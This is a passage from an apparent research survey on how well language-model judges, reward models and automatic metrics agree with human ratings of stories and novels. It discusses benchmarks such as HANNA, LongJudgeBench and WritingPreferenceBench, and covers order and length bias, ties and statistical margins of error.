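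The researchers measured agreement with human raters in two ways. They compared scores for individual stories, and they also averaged the scores of all the stories by each system and compared the resulting rankings of systems. The Kendall correlations, averaged over the six aspects, were as follows for the simplest prompt:

| Scorer | Single stories | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga-13B | 0.25 | 0.70 |
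| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Llama-13B | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Best older metric | 0.18 | 0.57 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.70 would mean that Beluga ordered 85% of the pairs of systems as people did, and a correlation of 0.25 would mean that it ordered about 63% of the pairs of stories as they did. Averaging over many stories cancels much of the error in individual scores. A single human rater had a system-level correlation of 0.73 with the human average, although that figure is somewhat too high because the average includes the rater's own scores.

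Beluga therefore ranked these systems almost as well as a person would, but it ranked stories poorly. Even the 0.25 may overstate its ability to rank stories if, as with UNION, part of that score comes from telling good systems from bad ones.

Asking Beluga more times would have helped very little, because its errors were mostly the same each time. Its average over three attempts had a reliability of 0.93 for coherence and 0.80 for surprise, compared with 0.29 and 0.28 for the average of the human raters. Removing all remaining random variation could raise its correlation with readers by only about 4% for coherence and 12% for surprise.

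Chhun and colleagues found that agreement with people tended to fall when they gave the models the guidelines HANNA's human raters had used. Llama-13B's system-level correlation, for example, dropped from 0.65 to 0.45. Adding a human story for comparison lowered agreement on individual stories but slightly raised it at the system level. Asking for an explanation made little difference to most of the results.

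The explanations were often weak. Crowd workers checked 100 that Beluga wrote when its prompt included the guidelines, and found claims that the story didn't support in 31% of them. Beluga gave no explanation in 40% of all its ratings with that prompt, although the prompt asked for one. A developer who uses such explanations to find a story's faults should check them against the text.

### Newer judges and longer texts

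*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer texts. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes 263 pairs of creative texts in Chinese and English from an existing collection, WritingPreferenceBench. The texts, written by more than 20 language models, average about 3,500 tokens and include fiction, poetry, scripts, humour and some non-fiction.

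Professional evaluators scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The collection includes a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3. The two texts in a pair also have similar lengths and no obvious errors, so a judge can't succeed by looking for mistakes.

Seven models judged every pair in both orders, and one of them (Qwen3-32B) was tested both with and without written reasoning. The last column in the table follows from the others, because a judge whose verdict depends on the order is right once and wrong once, and so scores exactly 50% on that pair.

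| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with a rubric | Pairs decided by order | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 60.6% | 16.0% | 63.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 58.6% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 56.6% |
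| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% | 55.4% |

These results are poor, since guessing gives 50%. The margins of error are roughly three to six points, so neither GPT model clearly beat guessing with the plain prompt. The best prompted judge on LitBench reached 73%, but the stories in that benchmark were written by people and each label was based on many votes.

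On average, rubrics raised judges' accuracy only from 57.7% to 57.8%, but on one set of research reports in the same benchmark they raised it from 55% to 71%. A judge can use a rubric to check whether a report covers a topic, but a criterion such as "emotional resonance" still requires a subjective judgment about what is moving.

Presentation order strongly affected the choices of several models. A judge choosing at random would pick the same position in both orders for half of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini did so for 78.7%, which means it strongly favoured one position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 163 of the 263 pairs (62%). On the other 100 pairs, it agreed with the professionals 72 times.

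Asking in both orders therefore shows which verdicts to distrust, as well as cancelling the bias. A developer could use DeepSeek's verdict when its two answers agree and send the other pairs to a person, although in this test that would have been 62% of all pairs. Agreement between the two orders doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but agreed with the professionals on only 57% of its consistent pairs.

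Newer models are already in use, and some may judge better. But general ability was a poor guide to judging ability in this test, because the relatively small Qwen3-32B did better than Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. Some recent studies still use older judges, such as the 2024 Llama model that Tutone and colleagues tested in August 2026.

### Length, polish and machine-written prose

Length is harder to study than order because readers also tend to prefer longer stories. Before LitBench filtered its pairs, the longer story won 65% of them, so a judge that simply favoured length would have looked fairly accurate. The direct test would be to pad a story without improving it and see whether its score rises. LongJudgeBench pairs creative texts of similar length, which removes most of the bias's effect on the results but doesn't measure the bias. Its judges were at least as accurate on longer creative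 texts as on shorter ones.

Indirect evidence suggests that judges overvalue detail. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the judge's creativity scores correlated more closely with its elaboration scores than with its scores for any other aspect, which wasn't true of readers' ratings. Elaborate stories are usually longer, so length and detail may both affect the judge's scores.

Language models can also overrate polished text that lacks substance. In one case from LongJudgeBench, a report of about 12,000 tokens discussed a chemistry problem at length but gave only a few sentences to the user's question. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A story can have the same fault, with fluent description and no plot, but a single research report doesn't show how often judges overrate such stories.

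Judges are often too generous as well. Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *CS4*, found that GPT-3.5 often gave machine-written stories the highest possible mark, so they showed it each story next to a baseline story for the same instruction, in random order, and asked for marks for both. With a fixed baseline, each of the other stories needs only one comparison. Random order is a weaker safeguard than asking in both orders, because any bias towards one position balances out over many stories but can still affect a single verdict.

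Another remedy is to ask explicitly for weaknesses. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, a 2025 study by Yang and Jin, found that language-model judges focused on a novel's strengths and gave good scores to books that readers disliked. When the prompt asked for both strengths and weaknesses, the judges became too critical.

The preference for machine-written text is the largest clearly measured distortion. GPT-4o's score of 7.5% on the *New Yorker* paragraphs and the near-perfect marks from Tutone's judge both showed it. The two best judges in Chhun and colleagues' study also rated newer models' stories 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on average than human stories. People didn't rate those newer stories, so some of that lead may have been deserved.

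Beluga gave Llama-30B's stories a higher average score than its own (4.08 against 3.84), so self-preference can't fully explain these results. The bias seems to extend to machine prose in general, so excluding a judge's own stories from a test isn't enough to remove it. A safer design compares human stories only with each other and machine stories only with each other, as LongJudgeBench does for creative writing, but this can't show which group is better.

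### Judging coherence one sentence at a time

Developers can also train a judge on human labels for the aspect they care about. For *CoheSentia*, Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023) collected such labels for coherence. They had GPT-3 write 500 stories averaging 6.5 sentences, corrected the grammar, and had trained raters score each story in two ways.

In the first rating method, a rater read the whole story and scored it from 0 to 100. In the second, the rater saw one sentence at a time, decided whether it fitted what came before, and gave reasons if it didn't, then scored the whole story at the end. For example, a story called "The Unforgiving Road" opens with three sentences about a long, bumpy road, which all three raters accepted. They all rejected the last sentence, in which a man the story hasn't introduced is angry with his friend.

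Reading sentence by sentence raised raters' agreement on the final score from 0.66 to 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The procedure probably helped by giving raters the same faults to count. The number of faults correlated at -0.89 with the final score.

Missing links between sentences correlated more strongly with the coherence score (-0.81) than contradictions (-0.63) or irrelevant material (-0.44) did. A model trained on these scores would therefore mainly learn to judge links between sentences, even though its output is called coherence.

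Maimon and Tsarfaty then trained several language models on about 400 of the stories to predict which of five coherence levels each story belonged to. The models did badly, and larger ones were only slightly better than smaller ones. They learned more from the scores that raters gave after going through a story sentence by sentence. The test set had only about 50 stories, so small differences between models mean little.

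GPT-3.5, without task-specific training, had an F1 score of 24% on the five levels, which is close to guessing. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On individual sentences, its F1 for coherence was 72%. That task is easier because it has only two possible answers, but the gap suggests that a general model works better when it checks each sentence in context and counts the faults than when it gives a single score.

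### Learning one reader's taste

Faults in coherence are arguably the same for everyone, but taste varies from reader to reader. PerSE, the evaluator in *Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), predicts how a particular person would rate a plot. It is given a few of that person's earlier reviews and scores, and it generates a review and score for a new plot in that person's style.

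The researchers trained PerSE, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on film reviews from IMDb. One version of the training set has 12,041 examples from 1,336 reviewers. They summarised the plots and changed the names so that a model couldn't recall what people had said about a famous film. They tested PerSE on reviewers who were not in the training data, giving it three earlier reviews by each.

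| Method | Kendall correlation with the reviewer's scores |
|---|---|
| Average of the reviewer's three earlier scores | 0.230 |
| GPT-4 | 0.253 |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard recommendation method | 0.269 |
| PerSE | 0.293 |

PerSE did best, scoring 0.063 above the simple average in the first row. Much of the apparent skill, however, requires no understanding of stories. Some people give high scores to almost everything, and a method that accounts for this can predict many of their ratings without using the plot.

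Pairwise choices avoid much of this problem, because even a reader who rates everything highly has to pick one. The researchers also trained and tested PerSE on a second dataset of about 7,000 examples, in which 403 people compared two plots for the same premise on five aspects, including surprise and the quality of the ending. Given one earlier judgement from each reader, PerSE picked the same plot as the reader 60.2% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for GPT-4. Its advantage was largest for interest (62.1% to 50.2%) and smallest for surprise (61.6% to 59.6%). The modest accuracy isn't surprising, because it's hard to infer a reader's taste from one earlier judgement.

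### Creativity across kinds of text

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead sought a general standard of creativity. In *Evaluating Text Creativity across Diverse Domains*, they trained CrEval to compare two responses to the same instruction, because it is hard to say whether a good joke is more creative than a good poem. The training data contains more than 100,000 human-level responses and more than a million synthetic ones, each paired with its instruction. They found that CrEval needed both kinds.

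The project page for *Evaluating Text Creativity across Diverse Domains* lists 87 domains and a hand-labelled test set of more than 3,000 samples, on which CrEval agreed with people 18.7% more than GPT-4o did. The test covers lyrics, ancient and modern poetry, prose and jokes from Japanese and Chinese sources, so the overall figure doesn't show how well CrEval judges stories. The million synthetic examples have only approximate creativity labels, which can teach a model to tell dull responses from inventive ones but are weaker evidence about which of two good stories readers would find more creative.

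### Judging a whole novel

Many novels, unlike short stories, are too long for a model to read at once. For *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin collected 600 novels averaging 121,000 tokens, along with 340,000 reader reviews from Goodreads. They chose books published from 2024 onwards so that the judges couldn't have been trained on them.

When GPT-4o read entire books in one go, its overall scores had a Kendall correlation of only 0.055 with readers' average ratings. The researchers therefore tried three ways of dividing the work:

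| Method | What the judge does | GPT-4o's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Scores each chapter and averages the scores | 0.152 |
| Incremental updating | Revises its review and score after each chapter | 0.109 |
| Summary | Scores a plot summary, a character analysis and a few excerpts | 0.134 |

Updating did worst, probably because errors accumulated from chapter to chapter. The summary method is the cheapest because a developer can reuse one summary for many evaluations. Summaries from a much cheaper model also worked about as well. But a summary leaves out most of the prose, so a judge that relies on it has only the excerpts as evidence of style. Commercial models gave the same book different scores even with the temperature set to zero, so the researchers averaged five runs.

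They then trained NovelCritique, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 176,000 reviews of 450 of the books. It uses the summary method. Two corrections to the data addressed the habits of online reviewers. People with moderate opinions write fewer reviews, so the researchers removed reviews until the mix of star ratings for each book matched the ratings of everyone who had scored it. They also rescaled each reviewer's scores:

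$$S' = \frac{S - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}\,\sigma_{\text{plat}} + \mu_{\text{plat}}$$

Here $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reviewer's own ratings, and the other two symbols are the same figures for the whole website. Suppose a generous reviewer averages 4.5 stars with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the website averages 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0. A 4 from this reviewer is one standard deviation below their average, so it becomes a 3, which is one standard deviation below the website's average.

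On the other 150 books, NovelCritique's correlation with the average rating was 0.277, while no prompted model exceeded 0.152. With so few books, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.11. NovelCritique's lead is probably real, but the differences between the prompted methods could easily be due to chance. Some of the lead may come from learning which genres and premises Goodreads users like, because NovelCritique sees both.

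### Do separate scores measure separate things?

The average marks that Chhun and colleagues report for Beluga suggest that its six scores often provided fewer than six distinct pieces of information.

| Source of the stories | Coherence | Engagement | Complexity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 4.38 | 4.31 | 3.98 | 3.63 |
| Platypus2-70B | 4.31 | 4.19 | 3.88 | 3.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.25 | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.56 |
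| Llama-7B | 4.24 | 4.09 | 3.79 | 3.58 |
| Beluga-13B | 4.10 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 3.54 |
| Human writers | 3.55 | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.11 |
| GPT-2 | 2.36 | 2.67 | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| HINT, an older story generator | 1.31 | 1.58 | 1.43 | 1.49 |

The eight sources rank in exactly the same order on coherence, engagement and complexity. On surprise, the order differs only in that two pairs of neighbouring sources swap places. This pattern may be a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every rating. But some systems may really be better across these aspects, since a model that writes better sentences may also write better plots. Human ratings of coherence and engagement in HANNA overlap too.

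A partial correlation can help separate the two explanations. It measures how well a judge's surprise scores ($j$) agree with readers' surprise ratings ($s$) after removing what both share with readers' overall ratings ($q$):

$$r_{js \cdot q} = \frac{r_{js} - r_{jq}\,r_{sq}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{jq}^2)(1-r_{sq}^2)}}$$

Suppose the judge's surprise scores correlate at 0.30 with readers' surprise ratings and at 0.60 with overall quality, and readers' surprise ratings correlate at 0.50 with overall quality. The top of the fraction is then 0.30 - 0.60 × 0.50 = 0, so the judge's surprise scores add nothing to a general impression of quality. If their correlation with overall quality were only 0.20, the whole fraction would be 0.24, and the scores would carry some information about surprise itself.

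NovelCritique's results don't show whether it can judge different aspects of a book separately, because Goodreads readers gave each book only one overall rating. To score an aspect, the model writes a critique of it, turns the critique into an overall assessment and scores that. Its scores for plot, characters and emotional impact each correlated with the readers' ratings at about 0.27 or 0.28, almost the same as its overall score did. This could mean that all three aspects matter equally to readers, or that the model gives much the same assessment whichever aspect it is judging.

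Some overlap between aspects can be useful, because shared information can help a model learn, especially when there are few examples for each aspect. In PerSE, a single model trained on all five aspects did better on most of them than models trained on one aspect each.

Still, one overall impression can't explain all of a judge's scores. For the judge that Tutone and colleagues tested, creativity scores were unrelated to usefulness or surprise scores. But that judge failed to predict readers' surprise ratings, so a separate score isn't necessarily accurate.

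## How metrics are validated against human ratings

Researchers validate a metric by running it on stories that people have already judged and measuring how well its scores agree with those judgments. High agreement can mean that the metric is good or that the test was easy.

### Stories, raters and statistics

The difficulty of a validation test depends on which stories it includes. Almost any metric appears to agree well with human ratings on a collection that mixes professional fiction with broken machine text. A developer who wants to pick the best of 16 drafts from one current model needs to know how well the metric performs on drafts that share a prompt, a style and a level of competence.

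The choice of raters determines whose taste the metric is tested against. Having more people rate each story makes the human scores less noisy, and using a larger pool of raters overall makes the result less likely to reflect a few people's habits.

The statistic should match what the metric is for:

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Comparing story-writing systems | How well the metric orders the systems' average scores |
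| Choosing among drafts | Pairwise accuracy on stories by one system for one prompt |
| Rejecting bad stories | How many bad stories pass the cutoff and how many good ones fail it |

The choice of correlation coefficient matters too, because one extreme story can dominate Pearson's r. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of translation metrics, gives an example in which adding a single extreme point to noisy data produces a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's tau is only 0.82.

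### Ranking systems and ranking stories

A metric can rank systems perfectly and still be nearly useless for judging single stories. In this invented example, three systems each write one story per prompt, for three prompts. Each cell gives the readers' score followed by the metric's.

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 3 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
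| B | 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| C | 3 / 5 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |

The averages agree exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. Within the prompts, however, the metric orders only five of the nine pairs of stories (56%) as the readers did. For prompt 2, it gives its highest score to the story that readers liked least. The metric's errors on single stories are large but cancel out when averaged.

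Deutsch and colleagues describe, for translations, several ways to compute a correlation for single texts, which also apply to stories. Researchers can pool all the texts, compare texts with the same source (for stories, the same prompt), or compare texts by the same system. Pooling can inflate a metric's correlation, because distinguishing better systems from worse ones raises it. UNION's correlations, for example, fell sharply when Guan and colleagues computed them for one generator at a time.

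A developer choosing among drafts needs a comparison of several stories by the same system for the same prompt, and none of these groupings quite provides that. The test in which annotators ranked 16 stories that one model wrote for each premise is a rare example with whole stories.

### What to do with ties

Readers often give two stories the same score, and the usual statistics handle this badly. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six texts:

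| | Scores for the six texts | Pairs judged correctly | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 14 of 15 | 0.78 |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 of 15 | 0.77 |

Metric 1 correctly gives the first four texts equal scores and makes one mistake. Metric 2 gives those four texts different scores, so it gets six pairs wrong. Tau-b, a common version of Kendall's tau, gives the two metrics almost the same score. Three older versions give metric 2 a perfect 1.0 because they ignore every pair that people rated as tied.

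Deutsch and colleagues recommend measuring pairwise accuracy and counting a correctly predicted tie as a success. By itself, this would penalise metrics that output long decimals, because their scores almost never tie. In the paper's translation data, two trained metrics tied on at most 1.3% of pairs, while a GPT-4 judge tied on 47% to 70%. Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration, which treats very close scores as equal and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Reward models and prompted judges differ in the same way when they score stories, so tie calibration should be useful there too, ideally with a threshold chosen on separate stories.

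Ties can also inflate a correlation. If a metric gives every text in a group the same score, the correlation for that group is undefined, and researchers usually leave the group out of the average. A metric's average correlation can then rise if its scores tie on the hard groups. Deutsch and colleagues greatly improved a leading translation metric's correlation just by rounding its scores into a few buckets.

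Many preference benchmarks avoid ties by including only pairs with a clear winner. This makes the labels more reliable, but the benchmark can't show whether a metric rates equally good stories as equal.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

When raters disagree, even a perfect metric can't match their ratings perfectly. Suppose each story's average rating is its true quality plus a random error, and let $R$ be the reliability of the averages, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences between stories. A metric's correlation with the ratings is then

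$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is its correlation with true quality. The ceiling is therefore $\sqrt{R}$. If the reliability is 0.49, a metric with an observed correlation of 0.35 has a true correlation of 0.50.

Disagreement among readers limits how high pairwise accuracy can go. If 70% of readers prefer the better story in every pair, a metric that always picks the better story matches a single reader's choice 70% of the time and the majority choice of three readers 78% of the time.

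Researchers can also compare the metric with a single human rater by leaving out one rater, averaging the others' ratings, and checking how well the omitted rater and the metric each agree with that average. A metric that does as well as the omitted rater could replace one rater, but not a panel. It could also agree with the average more closely than a typical rater does, because one person's ratings include that person's own errors.

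These ceilings are based on treating disagreement among raters as noise. If it partly reflects taste, an evaluator given a reader's earlier ratings can predict that reader's other ratings better than these ceilings imply.

### Margins of error

For a metric that is right about half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs, 5 points with 400 and 2 points with 2,500. These figures assume the pairs are independent, which they often aren't. LitBench's 2,480 test pairs use only 3,543 stories, so many stories appear more than once. *EnGRICH* (2026), which tests generative reward models on LitBench, mentions that the released test file also contains repeated comparisons. A safer way to estimate the margin is to randomly resample whole prompts many times, with all their stories, and measure how much the result varies.

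When two metrics judge the same pairs, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of pairs and one is 5 percentage points more accurate, it takes about 460 pairs to reduce that margin to 5 points.

### Why the source of the labels matters

A Reddit vote reflects the forum's taste and the story's visibility as well as the story's quality, and an editor's revision also reflects that editor's training. A metric can learn these influences from its training labels, which raises its score on tests that use labels from the same source. For example, if a metric learned from unfiltered Reddit votes to prefer longer stories, testing it on new prompts from the same forum would not reveal that bias.

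After their main experiments, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 human-written paragraphs to the training data for the Writing Quality Reward Model. They gave every paragraph by five award-winning authors a score of 10, and every paragraph by writing students published in literary magazines a 7.5. The retrained model gave other texts by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while the medians for language models were between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompts contained little detail. Chakrabarty and colleagues see this as evidence of generalisation. The result shows that the model can recognise such writing in new texts, but not that readers would agree with the scores, because nobody had judged the added paragraphs.

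The problem gets worse when a model supplies the test labels. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on Reddit votes as its reference judge, and acknowledges that the models it tests share the judge's model family and derived labels. The tested models may therefore share the judge's mistakes, which would be counted as correct answers.

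### HANNA and its 72 metrics

Chhun and colleagues built HANNA in 2022 to find out whether the metrics then in use could replace readers. They took 96 prompts from WritingPrompts, each with one human story, and collected one story per prompt from each of ten systems, for a total of 1,056 stories. Three systems were purpose-built story generators, and the other seven were general language models, such as GPT-2, that the researchers trained further on WritingPrompts. Current models write far better stories, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

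Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria, for 28 cents per story. They had to name the first character mentioned, and the researchers rejected ratings made in under 30 seconds. The workers also saw the human story for the same prompt, to help them calibrate. That may have favoured reference-based metrics, which compare each story with the same human story.

The 72 metrics were variants of about 20 methods, including BLEU, MoverScore and simple counts of repeated words. The next table gives the highest absolute Pearson correlation that any of them reached. The ceilings come from applying the square-root formula to the published reliability figures.

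| Criterion | Best metric for single stories | Its correlation | Approximate ceiling | Best correlation for whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | Repeated three-word runs | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Empathy | S3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Surprise | Share of words not in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Engagement | BERTScore | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
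| Complexity | chrF | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The single-story results look less bad when compared with their ceilings. The best coherence metric reached about 70% of its ceiling, although that ceiling could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.69 because the reliability of the coherence ratings is so uncertain. But the highest of 72 correlations is partly due to luck. The top three metrics for each criterion did not differ significantly, and simple counts came first for both coherence and surprise. BERTScore and chrF, which matches short runs of characters, significantly outperformed BLEU and ROUGE on every criterion except relevance.

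The system-level correlations are high but based on only ten systems, so a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. Readers gave HINT an average rating of 1.86 and Fusion 2.14, while the other eight systems averaged between 2.36 and 2.73. A metric could therefore get a high correlation largely by scoring those two lowest.

When Chhun and colleagues removed the weakest systems one by one, most correlations between metrics and human ratings fell, then rose again as the number of remaining systems approached four. They suggest that metrics can work for a few systems of similar quality. But the rise may be due to chance, because with only four systems, the absolute correlation between two unrelated sets of scores averages about 0.5.

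Another test was whether a metric could identify which of two systems was reliably better. DepthScore and BaryScore did badly, despite having some of the highest system-level correlations. Chhun and colleagues recommended chrF for single stories and BARTScore for systems as better choices than BLEU, but strongly advised researchers to keep using human raters.

### WritingPreferenceBench

WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026), was designed to be much harder. It tests whether evaluators can judge style and creativity when neither text in a pair has obvious errors. The benchmark was first released in 2025 and revised in January 2026. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in 51 categories, only 15 of which are fiction. The others include poems, speeches, marketing emails and meeting minutes.

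Two creative-writing instructors drafted the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. Twenty language models then wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers because they had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt.

Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the answers from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative and publishable). Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The first rule excludes few pairs by itself, since three people who each prefer one of two texts always produce a majority. The second is stricter. They say they also removed pairs in which something else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference.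 They measured agreement during training but give no figure for it, so the highest accuracy a metric could be expected to reach on the benchmark is unknown.

The test covered seven reward models and 14 prompted judges. Four of the reward models were scalar, which give each text a single score, and three were generative, which write out their reasoning first. The scalar models averaged 52.7% and the judges 53.9%. The table shows the results by language, with averages calculated from the published scores.

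| Evaluator | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four scalar reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, the best scalar model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Fourteen prompted judges, average | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best judge in English | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

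The 81.8% reported in the abstract for generative reward models is one model's score in one language. The other five generative scores range from 50.3% to 73.3%, and all six average 64.6%. That average is the fair figure to compare with 52.7%, and it reduces the generative models' advantage from 29 points to 12.

Ying and colleagues' data give little support to their conclusion that judging writing may require explicit reasoning. Two generative models of the same size that both reason before judging are 25 points apart in English, and judges with built-in reasoning did no better than the others. On LitBench, reasoning lowered the accuracy of trained models.

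The four scalar models weren't designed to judge creative writing, and one of them, AceMath, was built to judge solutions to maths problems. Their low average therefore doesn't mean that reward models can't learn to do so.

### Errors and small samples

The results table for reward models contains an apparent copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English average, 46.8%, and identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, differing only on functional documents (48.0% and 49.0%). Two models from different developers, one almost four times the size of the other, are very unlikely to match this closely by chance. The January 2026 revision still has the duplicate scores. Correcting them would probably change the 52.7% average by only a point or two, but Ying and colleagues also use the Skywork row as evidence that larger models are no better.

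The row with the headline result needs checking too. The discussion section gives 62.5% as the best result for a reward model across both languages, but the table lists 73.3% and 81.8%. The same model's score of 85.9% on English scripts is also odd. The other English script scores all fit a total of 22 or 23 pairs, but no whole number of correct answers out of 22 or 23 gives 85.9%. The score could be an average over several runs.

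Ying and colleagues emphasise how much scores vary between genres. A prominent example is Chinese poetry, where AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that there were only 11 pairs. AceMath was therefore right on 2 pairs and Skywork-Gemma on 9. A model that guessed at random would score at least that far from 50% about once in 15 attempts.

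Some differences between genres are more consistent. The 14 judges averaged 66% on Chinese fiction, 53% on English fiction and 37% or 38% on Chinese promotional writing. Every judge scored below 50% on promotional writing, which suggests that they systematically favored the texts annotators liked less rather than guessing. An overall average near 50% can therefore combine real ability in some genres with systematic disagreement in others.

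### Were the lengths matched?

According to the abstract, the two texts in each pair are matched for length. The benchmark's own statistics don't support this:

| | Preferred text | Rejected text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, mean words | 1,450 | 840 | 73% |
| English, median words | 962 | 792 | 21% |
| Chinese, mean words | 1,874 | 1,458 | 28% |
| Chinese, median words | 1,341 | 1,219 | 10% |

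The preferred English text in each pair is on average 610 words longer than the rejected one. The medians are closer, so a minority of very long texts probably accounts for much of the difference. Ying and colleagues treat the wider spread of lengths among preferred texts as a sign that creative writing varies more than mediocre writing does. That may be true, but the pairs are still not matched for length.

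The missing baseline is the accuracy of always choosing the longer text. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) describes a notable bias towards longer answers among language-model judges. If the longer text was preferred in most pairs, this bias would have inflated the judges' 53.9%, making them look better at judging style than they are. The same bias could also have contributed to the 81.8%.

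The same doubt applies to LongJudgeBench, because Chen and colleagues took its 263 creative pairs from this collection. Some of their judges were more accurate on longer texts, possibly because those texts differed more in length.

### Metrics that fail on each other's tests

In two published tests, metrics trained on either Reddit votes or editors' preferences mostly failed to predict the other. This suggests that they don't measure a general quality of writing, since a metric that did should do reasonably well on both.

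Fein and colleagues tested their best vote-trained model on the five parts of the Writing Quality benchmark. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts. The last column gives the scores of the Writing Quality Reward Model, which was trained on professional writers' edits.

| Part | What it compares | Length in words | LitBench model | 95% interval | Edit-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
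| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI text | 200–400 | 50.2% | 47–53% | 99.8% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 200–400 | 66.8% | 61–72% | 67.3% |
| LAMP test set | AI text before and after editing | 200–400 | 47.8% | 45–51% | 72.6% |
| Art or Artifice | AI stories with human or other AI stories | 1,500–3,000 | 47.2% | 39–55% | 80.6% |
| LM Arena | Two chatbot answers | 200–2,500 | 53.8% | 52–56% | 51.0% |

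The LitBench model averages 53.1% across the five parts, compared with 78% on its own test set. It is indistinguishable from guessing on three parts and barely better than guessing on LM Arena, but it does as well as the edit-trained model on Style Mimic.

Xia and colleagues tested the Writing Quality Reward Model on StoryRMB, where a metric has to find the best of four stories. It chose correctly 24.0% of the time, while guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy ranged from 16.6% when the best story stood out mainly for coherence to 31.1% when it stood out for fluency. This pattern is consistent with its training on edits to single paragraphs, which teach a model about prose but not about plot.

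General reward models have similar trouble. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork scores 93% on RewardBench, a widely used general benchmark, but 60.5% on their own benchmark. Xia and colleagues found that the same model picked the best story in only 31.0% of StoryRMB's sets.

Text length is a poor explanation for most of the LitBench model's failures. Three parts of the Writing Quality benchmark have texts of the same length, and the model scored 67% on one of them but about 50% on the other two. Length could matter more for Art or Artifice, because LitBench excluded stories longer than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). Length may also explain the edit-trained model's failure on StoryRMB, since that model was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words.

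The difference between human and AI text fits the LitBench results better, because the model was trained only on human stories and did well only where both texts were human. Fein and colleagues also point to this difference, along with the difference between whole stories and edited drafts. In their reader test, crowd workers agreed with the model on AI stories only 56.4% of the time, which is consistent with the model doing worse on AI text.

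The edit-trained model chose the human paragraph almost every time in Synthetic Mirror, but it did not show the same preference for human writing on StoryRMB. Its 24.0% score there amounts to about 272 correct sets. Even if all of those were among the 509 sets with a human story, the model chose an AI story in at least 237 of the 509. It may prefer polished AI prose to amateur writing, since the human stories in StoryRMB are by Reddit users, whereas the human paragraphs in Synthetic Mirror are by *New Yorker* authors.

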